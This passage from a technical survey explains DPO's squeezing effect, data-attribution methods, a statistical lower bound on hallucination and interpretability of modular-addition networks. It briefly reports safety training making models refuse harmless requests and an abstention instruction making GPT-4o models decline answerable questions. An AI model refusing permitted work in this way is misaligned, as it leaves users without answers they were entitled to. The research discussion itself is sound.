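One application is to fine-tuning on model answers. Training on the answer to one question also raises the probability of giving that answer to another, because the two examples have similar gradients. Ren and Sutherland measured this effect and found that it continued throughout training, which may be why fine-tuned models sometimes insert facts from unrelated answers. Examples can have similar gradients even when their meanings differ. Answers written by ChatGPT, for instance, all strongly reinforced one another, whatever they were about.

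Their best-known result concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer *relative* to the rejected one. In practice, the probabilities of both answers often fall, as do those of their rephrased versions, which leaves the question of where the probability goes.

Ren and Sutherland's explanation is the *squeezing effect*. A model turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. When a training step pushes down a rejected answer, the score of every other answer rises in proportion to its current probability, so the answer that was already the most likely gains most. Here is one step of size 1 with four possible answers:

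| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 70% | 80% |
| Preferred | 20% | 14% |
| Another | 9% | 6% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The preferred answer's probability fell by six percentage points, even though the rejected answer's probability was below one percent to begin with. The effect is worst when the rejected answer is already unlikely, which is common in DPO because people or other models often wrote the answers in advance.

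The example leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred answer. If both answers were single tokens after the same prompt, that push would cancel the squeezing, and the preferred answer would gain. Real answers are longer. After the first token that differs, the upward push and the downward push on the rejected answer act on different predictions, so the upward push may not cancel the squeezing. Ren and Sutherland left a detailed analysis of this case to later work.

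They tested the account on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each position in the preferred answer, they recorded the probability of the model's most likely token. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 during DPO, while the other answers they tracked became less likely. They also tried fine-tuning on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that DPO would no longer be pushing down answers that were already very unlikely. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of the usual procedure in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Before DPO, the usual model had done slightly better with both judges.

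The remedy's success supports the explanation but doesn't rule out others. Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use a score to find the training pairs most responsible for the drop, and recommend pairs whose answers are sufficiently distinct. Filtering out the worst pairs helped in their experiments. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that the drop is inevitable because the expected log-ratio between the trained model and its starting point cannot be positive. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. These accounts could all be partly right, but they lead to different advice about which data to collect and how to train on it.

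### TRAK: attribution with gradients

Data attribution is the reverse problem of finding which training examples caused a given output. Developers could use it to find mislabelled or maliciously planted data. The natural definition of an example's influence is how much the output would change if the model were retrained without it, but measuring this for every example would take one training run per example. The datamodels method instead trains on many random subsets of the data and fits a formula to the results, but this can still take tens of thousands of runs or more.

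Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, avoid most of the retraining by pretending that the trained network is linear in its weights. This is the attribution method that Simon and colleagues list among their local theories. It has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's output for every training example and for the output in question. The output is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer.
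2. Shrink each gradient with a random projection to get a short vector $\phi$. For a model with 100 million parameters, the gradients of a million examples would fill about 400 terabytes. Vectors of 4,000 numbers would fill 16 gigabytes.
3. Give each training example $i$ the score $\tau_i = \phi(x')^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$, where the rows of $\Phi$ are the projected gradients of the training examples.
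4. Average over several models trained on random subsets, to reduce the effect of random starting weights.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, since most examples have almost no effect on any given output.

Like the one-step rule, the score in step 3 contains the overlap of two gradients and the error on the training example, $1-p_i$. The matrix in the middle accounts for the other training examples. If the training data contain a thousand near-copies of a sentence, each copy's gradient may overlap strongly with the output's, but removing one copy would change almost nothing because the others have nearly the same effect on the model. The matrix therefore lowers each copy's score.

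For a test question about the musical genre of the band Lindisfarne, the most helpful training example TRAK found was a question about the genre of music at a nightclub. The similarity between the two questions is weak evidence that one influenced the model's answer to the other. Park and colleagues point out that two images can look alike without one having much effect on how the model treats the other.

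Park and colleagues' *linear datamodeling score* is a stricter test. They drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five models on each. TRAK predicts the output for each half by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score measures how well these predictions rank the 100 halves by the retrained models' actual output, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. On image classifiers and a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK matched the accuracy of datamodels with over 100 times less computation on average.

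### How wrong the linear approximation is

TRAK's success doesn't show that its assumptions are accurate. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) found mathematically that linearising introduces an error of the same order as the influence itself. In their simulation with a small classifier, linearising made the influences 60 to 80% too large.

TRAK works because relevant examples have much more influence than irrelevant ones, and linearising preserves this gap. Tong and colleagues measured how much each training example influenced the model's output for that same example and how much it influenced unrelated outputs. They divided the 5th percentile of the first group by the 95th percentile of the second, so a ratio above 1 means the groups are mostly separate. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 after linearising.

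The random projection did more harm. The classifier had 200 parameters, and the ratio fell to 1.11 with projection to 100 dimensions, 0.89 with 50 and 0.42 with 20. People who use TRAK on large networks reduce the number of dimensions by a much larger factor. TRAK did well in Park and colleagues' tests, so large networks presumably tolerate projection better, but not every projection will necessarily work. The proofs also require more training examples than parameters, while fine-tuning an LLM usually involves fewer.

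TRAK is therefore suited to listing training examples that may have influenced an output. It would be a poor basis for dividing royalties among the writers of the training data, because that requires knowing how large each example's influence was.

### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, get the sizes right by dropping the assumption that the network is linear in its weights. They give each training example $i$ an importance $w_i$, normally 1, that multiplies its loss, and calculate how fast the final output would change with $w_i$. For plain gradient descent the result is

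$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\sum_t \nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)\cdot s_{t+1}$$

The sum runs over the steps $t$ that use the example, $\ell_i$ is the loss on it, and $s_{t+1}$ is the sensitivity of the *final* output to the weights just after that step. Later training can reinforce or undo the effect of an earlier step, and $s$ accounts for this. The method computes $s$ backwards through the run, starting from the last step. If training consists of a single step, $s$ is the gradient of the output, and the formula reduces to the NTK rule.

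MAGIC still uses a linear approximation, but in the importance given to each training example instead of the network's weights. This is very accurate for small changes to the data. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, the rank correlation between predicted and true losses was 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, which they fine-tuned with LoRA, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%.

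The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which Park and colleagues designed to predict the average over many training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fixed the random starting weights and the order of the data, and asked how that particular run would have changed. Even so, the result for Gemma counts against the kernel view, because a fixed kernel should work best in fine-tuning. TRAK also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and a short fine-tuning run may stop well before that.

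MAGIC is accurate, but it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it has to start again for every output it explains. On the image classifier, one output took 15 minutes on a single chip, while TRAK and a rival method, EK-FAC, took 20 to 100 times as long. But their running time hardly grows with the number of outputs, so they become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 outputs. MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the data's importance has a predictable effect. Standard training often isn't smooth, and making it so can take some work.

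At this rate, explaining one output of a pretrained LLM would take as much compute as several pretraining runs. Methods that need less compute can handle large models, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) is a software library for attribution at LLM scale. But checking these methods' accuracy with the linear datamodeling score takes 100 to 500 retrained models, which is infeasible for a leading LLM. Evidence that attribution works for pretraining therefore has to come mostly from tests on smaller models and on fine-tuning.

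Accurate attribution wouldn't be enough to decide which data to use next, either. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on now, because it may have already learned all it can from them. The paper proposes judging attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining, and argues that attribution's distinctive contribution is to explain *why* some data help.

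### What the kernel theory contributed

The NTK comes from an exact theory of infinitely wide networks, which is wrong about how LLMs learn in pretraining. But the overlap of two gradients is well defined in any smooth network at any moment, so researchers can use it without accepting the rest of the theory. For example, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the kernel to study why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to a form of reinforcement learning and uses it to flag harmful tokens before the model trains on them.

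This gives some support to Simon and colleagues' claim that finding the right basic objects helps applied work long before a full theory exists. But the kernel theory is only partly responsible. Statisticians developed influence functions, which also combine the gradients of two examples, decades before anyone defined the NTK, and researchers had applied them to neural networks by 2017. Park and colleagues acknowledge that TRAK's central formula also follows from an influence function with a standard approximation to the Hessian. The kernel theory gave them reason to think that treating a large network as linear might work, and they measured how well it worked by retraining on subsets of the data.

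## A statistical lower bound on false statements

Data attribution can trace a false claim to the training text that contains it, but models also make false claims that appear nowhere in their training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

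Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this kind hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that under certain conditions a model that predicts text well has to produce some of them, even if its training data contain no errors. The proof applies to any program that learns a probability distribution from a sample of text, so it explains one behaviour of LLMs without referring to neurons, weights or gradients.

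The theory concerns *arbitrary facts*, which nobody can infer from other facts by a rule or pattern. Examples are someone's birthday and what they had for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned how numbers work can get it right without having seen that comparison before.

### How many facts the training data leave out

A model can't learn an arbitrary fact that is missing from its training data. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but in 1953 I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how often they will come up.

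Suppose the training data consist of $N$ statements in random order, each giving one person's birthday. The last statement was new when it arrived only if that person's birthday appears nowhere else in the data. Any of the statements could have been last, so the chance that the last one was new equals the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once. The chance that the *next* statement will be new is almost the same. This share is the singleton rate:

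$$\text{sr} = \frac{\text{number of facts that appear exactly once}}{N}$$

If 2,000 of 10,000 birthday statements are singletons, about 20% of further statements from the same source should give a birthday that isn't in the data. The theory predicts errors on these unseen birthdays, even if the model has memorised all 2,000 singletons. The singleton count only estimates how often unseen birthdays will come up.

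### Why a good predictor has to guess

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to statements. If a model gives each of a set of statements probability $z$ of appearing, those statements should appear in real text with an average frequency of $z$.

In the example, 20% of real birthday statements are absent from the training data, so a calibrated model must put about 20% of its probability on statements absent from that data. Each person whose birthday is absent has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the model has no information to distinguish them. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements.

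Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because miscalibration raises the loss. Kalai and colleagues need only a weak form of calibration. They take all the responses whose probability under the model is above some threshold, and compare how often these occur in the training text and in the model's output. The difference is the miscalibration $\delta$. If these responses make up 30% of the training text but 20% of the output, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the model could lower its loss by scaling up their probabilities and scaling down the rest. $\delta$ equals the size of the slope of the loss under this rescaling. A model whose loss is at a minimum therefore has a $\delta$ of zero, provided its network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

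### From classification errors to false statements

The 2025 paper gives a more general argument that also covers errors about other kinds of fact. The argument rests on the claim that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. A classifier faces a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if it labels a statement "valid" whenever its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. It can make two kinds of mistake:

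- **It accepts an error.** Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates this one with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much.
- **It rejects a valid statement.** Suppose the rejected valid statements make up a share $r$ of the training text, and so $r/2$ of the test. The model must then give a total probability of at least $r - \delta$ to everything below the threshold. Valid statements can absorb at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest goes to errors.

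Adding the two gives

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's output that is false and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is its error rate on the test. For birthdays missing from the training data, no classifier can beat a coin flip, so $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is about 1/2. If the model always answers and is calibrated, the version of this bound for questions puts its error rate on those birthdays at 99.5% or more. Guessing dates at random would be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound loses very little here.

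### The bound and its correction terms

Combining this inequality with the singleton rate gives the main theorem for arbitrary facts. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $K$ is the number of possible wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest. The third term allows for the luck of the sample.

With 10,000 birthday statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the expected error rate of a calibrated model is about 20% or more. However, the theorem guarantees nothing for a sample this small, because the third term is 0.90. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term is 0.015 and the second is 2/364, or 0.005, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18%.

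These percentages weight each question by how often it comes up in the training data. Famous people's birthdays come up often and models rarely get them wrong, so the share of people whose birthday the model can't give correctly could be much higher than 20%.

Kalai and colleagues also show that the lower bound cannot be raised much in general. A program that memorises every fact in its training data, and guesses at random when it has to, is perfectly calibrated and has an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the larger example. An LLM could have a higher error rate, since it may not retain every fact in its training data.

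The 2023 version of the theorem is much weaker for birthdays. One of the correction terms it subtracts is 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays this is 300/364, or 0.82, so with a singleton rate of 20% the lower bound is below zero however large the sample is. That version is informative only where falsehoods outnumber facts by many thousands to one, as they do for statements about who ate what, where and when.

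### Which assumptions matter

Calibration matters most, because the theorem sets a lower bound, roughly the singleton rate, on the sum of the error rate and the miscalibration. A model can therefore avoid false statements by being badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts text very badly. So the theorem doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, although people have sometimes read it that way.

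In the theorem, a calibrated model says "I don't know" only as often as its training text does, and people who write about someone's birthday online usually know it. This differs from the everyday sense, in which a person who says "I don't know" whenever unsure is well calibrated. The 2023 theorem left out abstention. The 2025 version includes it, and the bound holds because a model that abstains only as often as the text does still guesses.

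The evidence that real models are calibrated comes from GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, its probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining, but less well after post-training (the later stages, including reinforcement learning). This fits the theory, which covers only base models, meaning those that have only been pretrained. But choosing among four options is much simpler than generating statements, and Kalai and Vempala concede that their own kind of calibration may be impossible to measure in many models, because a fact can be phrased in so many ways.

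The proofs also assume that nobody can make an educated guess about an unseen fact. That is reasonable for birthdays but less so for lunches, since some people eat the same thing every day. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 result depends on a related assumption, that all unseen statements are on average equally probable. Without it, the bound weakens as the training data grow and eventually guarantees nothing.

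*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) objects that these assumptions leave almost no chance of a correct guess, which would make scientific discovery impossible. The paper adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. If each such statement has a 10% chance of being true, a model that draws on them will produce, on average, nine falsehoods for every discovery. In their theory, a high singleton rate allows both discoveries and falsehoods.

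The proof also assumes that the model answers from its training data alone, so that its output is independent of the right answer to any question it hasn't seen. A model that looks the answer up doesn't meet this condition. Kalai and Vempala therefore consider consulting a database of facts a justified remedy, though it helps only if the search finds the answer.

Some of the simplifications, such as assuming error-free training data, probably make the bound too low. Others could make it too high. For example, Kalai and Vempala assume one fact per document but acknowledge that models might hallucinate less when documents contain several.

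### Experiments on the singleton rate

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the first experimental test of the bound. Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 records of films. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%. At a singleton rate of 100%, the minimum share of false records would be 100% if the bound did not subtract miscalibration, so the result is compatible with the bound only if miscalibration was large there. Miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate, but the size of both increases varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a qualitative guide and do not test it as an exact inequality.

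They then fine-tuned small, older language models on invented biographies and deliberately miscalibrated them to try to reduce hallucination. When the singleton rate was 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut a T5 model's false statements by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition cut them by 8 to 10%. The theorem allows a miscalibrated model to make fewer false statements but doesn't imply that it will, and it doesn't include the timing of repetition.

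In a more recent test, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA sequences, and scored them on answers published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singletons led to more correct proposals, and the relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. These results support the link between singletons and guesses about unseen facts, but they are only indirect evidence for the bound on false statements because the test mainly measured correct guesses.

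None of these experiments checks the bound on a leading LLM. That would require counting how often each fact appears in the pretraining data and testing the model before post-training, and companies rarely give outsiders access to that data or to the model at that stage.

### False statements with other causes

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and in 2023 lawyers were fined $5,000 for citing court cases that a chatbot had made up. The singleton rate doesn't explain most invented references. Kalai and Vempala expect a published work to appear many times in the training data, on its author's website and in various indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent one. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since a model also has to store many other facts.

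The singleton rate is also irrelevant to arithmetic and other reasoning errors. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and found one. The general inequality still applies to these errors, because a model that can't recognise the right count will also generate wrong ones. But the fault lies in the model, and more data of the same kind may not fix it.

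When a model misreports a document that the user has supplied, a program could in principle check the answer against the document and filter out mistakes, so these errors have no statistical minimum. The bound also does not cover misconceptions that the model copies from its training data. Nor does it address how a network recognises that a name is unfamiliar, which researchers study by looking at the network's circuits.

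### Do benchmarks reward guessing?

Since post-training can break calibration, developers could in principle teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scoring gives them too little incentive to do so. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" never earns it, so guessing always gives the higher expected score.

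They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Researchers have built separate tests for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think a few of these cannot outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

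$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering and should abstain. With a target of 50%, it would gain 0.6 points and should answer.

The arithmetic is sound, and the survey shows that the incentive exists, but it is much less clear how much of today's hallucination the incentive causes. Developers choose their own rewards for post-training and don't have to copy public benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, and this improvement came while the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing. To test the effect directly, researchers could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one loses points for wrong answers. The paper contains no such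 experiment, and Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

A simpler remedy is to instruct a model to abstain when the evidence is inadequate, but this may also make it decline questions it could answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested such an instruction on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using only 50 items. The instruction stopped both models from answering any question they should have declined, but both also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

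## A small network explained almost completely: modular addition

The lower bound on false statements applies to any program that learns from text, however it works internally. By contrast, research on modular addition explains almost everything that happens inside one small network, but the explanation applies only to that network.

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. On a clock with $P$ hours, the numbers run from 0 to $P-1$, and a sum that reaches $P$ starts again from 0.

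In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 parameters on addition modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible questions for training. The network soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, so it had apparently just memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose sharply to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this kind of late generalisation in *Grokking* and gave it that name.

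### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network does. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/P$ and the whole number $k$ is called the frequency. It stores the angle as a sine and a cosine, and adds two angles with the identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

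Take 10 + 5 on a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, so each hour is 30°. The number 10 becomes 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The number 5 becomes 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give a cosine of −0.43 + 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with that cosine and sine is 90°, which is 3 o'clock.

The network then gives every possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

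which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. One frequency gives only a narrow lead, because the neighbouring answers 2 and 4 score 0.87 against 1 for the right answer. Adding the scores from a second frequency, $k = 5$, widens it:

| Answer $c$ | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with $k=1$ | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score with $k=5$ | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
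| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

With 113 numbers the problem is worse, because on any single frequency some wrong answer scores 99.8% as high as the right one. The network uses five frequencies. Its embeddings supply the sines and cosines, its attention and neurons form the products, and its output weights compute the scores.

### How well the account fits the network

Many other methods would give the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues looked for signs of this one in the weights. They used a Fourier transform to split the embeddings into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had non-negligible strength, and the later parts of the network used five of these. The weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines of the same five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of their total size left over.

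If the account is right, the output weights should extract $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ from the neurons. For each of the five frequencies, these functions explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the measured values. Individual neurons fit less closely, with a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explaining more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons.

The team also altered the network to test this account. Replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Erasing everything except the five frequencies from the output lowered the loss by 70%, so most of what the account leaves out was slightly harmful. But when they erased the ten directions in the activations that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives every answer the same probability.

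Nanda and colleagues say they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. This slightly overstates the result, because 79 neurons don't fit the formulas well and the account doesn't explain why training led to these five frequencies. Still, the account predicts the effects of changing the network in a level of detail that few explanations of neural networks match. Producing it took a great deal of work by hand.

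### Gradual change beneath a sudden jump

Once they knew the algorithm, the team went back through training to see when it formed, using two *progress measures*. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the new algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed from the output. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

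These measures divide training into three phases:

1. **Memorisation**, up to about pass 1,400. The network learns the training answers and makes no use of the key frequencies.
2. **Circuit formation**, up to about pass 9,400. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat.
3. **Cleanup**, up to about pass 14,000. The network sheds the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly drops.

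So the network had built most of the algorithm well before its test results improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the method to other mathematical groups, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution drowning out the general one. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, probably caused the change. Both solutions fit the training data, but weight decay favours the trigonometric one because it needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok.

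This jump shows up in the test loss as well as in accuracy, so it doesn't come from all-or-nothing scoring. With enough training data, though, the training and test losses fell together, so the jump isn't an inevitable part of learning to add. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also removed grokking from tasks of this kind and produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules.

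Such measures would be useful for a large model that might suddenly gain a dangerous ability, but these would not have given a warning. Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump would come. The measures may not carry over even to similar tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) finds that one measure tracks grokking well in modular addition and a different one does in modular multiplication.

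### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that only some used the trigonometric method above, which the researchers call the Clock. Other networks used a method that nobody had described before, which the researchers call the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 5 lies on a line through the centre at 45°, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on this line, and every other sum has its own line, so the lines cut the circle like a pizza.

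The Clock algorithm has to multiply, which attention makes easy. The Pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, because both halves of a line correspond to the same sum. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$.

The Pizza has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is 0.97 from the centre, but that of 10 and 5 is only 0.26 away, where the lines are close together and easy to confuse. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre itself, which is on every line. The score therefore has an extra factor that shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle:

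$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues tested these formulas on a network in which they had held attention constant. When they isolated one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like decent support for the Clock. A single circle answered only about a third of the questions correctly, but the network combined six circles and answered them all correctly.

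When Zhong and colleagues varied how much the networks could use attention, those with little attention mostly learned the Pizza method and those with a lot mostly learned the Clock method. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock, and some networks seemed to mix the two methods. Most networks, however, fell into neither group. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was 6 to 12% among networks with two to four layers. The test for circles was strict and may have excluded a few near misses, but they left the other algorithms for later study.

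An explanation of one trained network is therefore not a theory of the task. These networks all answer correctly, so their answers can't show which algorithm each one uses. A theory of the task would have to predict which algorithm a given architecture and training set-up will produce, and the experiments with attention are only a start on that. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single algorithm at a more abstract level. This could be compatible with Zhong and colleagues' results, since two networks can implement the same abstract algorithm differently.

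### Proof length as a test of an explanation

Nanda and colleagues' evidence consists of separate checks, which don't give a single measure of how good the explanation is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps someone write a short proof that the network is accurate.

Running a small network on every possible input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but the proof is very long. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. A good explanation should let us prove a lower bound close to the true accuracy with little computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

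Gross and colleagues studied an easier task than modular addition, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers with about 8,300 parameters each and tried 102 proof strategies on them. The networks all work in much the same way. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, then copy whatever they attend to.

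| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| How the network divides into parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The most impressive proof is the middle one, which shows that if a network of this type is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Checking only the simple sequences reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shortest proof goes further by grouping all sufficiently small numbers together and assuming the worst case within the group.

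Shorter proofs give weaker bounds because the explanation is only approximately true. For example, attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. Proofs that relied on this pattern tended to give better bounds in networks that followed it more closely, which is some evidence that the method measures the quality of an explanation.

The main obstacle is the small terms that nobody can explain. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 of them, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, their sum will typically be about 0.3 in size, but a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 10. In these networks, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. When the team simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there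 is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the problem will be worse in networks with many layers.

Later researchers did obtain informative proofs for modular addition and other group operations, according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026). People wrote those proofs by hand, which is impractical for larger models, so the paper tries to derive proofs from features extracted by a program. Two other papers prove less. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies simplified versions of a transformer's blocks one at a time and then combines the certificates. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check claims about small circuits, and partly avoids the difficulty by building models designed to be checkable. It explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models.

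### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that researchers might avoid the problem of leftovers by accepting estimates that are right in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is pursuing this idea by seeking *mechanistic estimates*, predictions of a network's average behaviour made from its weights without running the network on any examples.

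Suppose a single neuron outputs $\max(0,x)$, where $x$ follows the standard normal distribution. Calculus gives its average output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Estimating that average from random inputs would take about 21,000 of them for a typical error of 1%. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC proposes the "matching sampling principle", which conjectures that, given suitable information about a network's structure, some mechanistic method will always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

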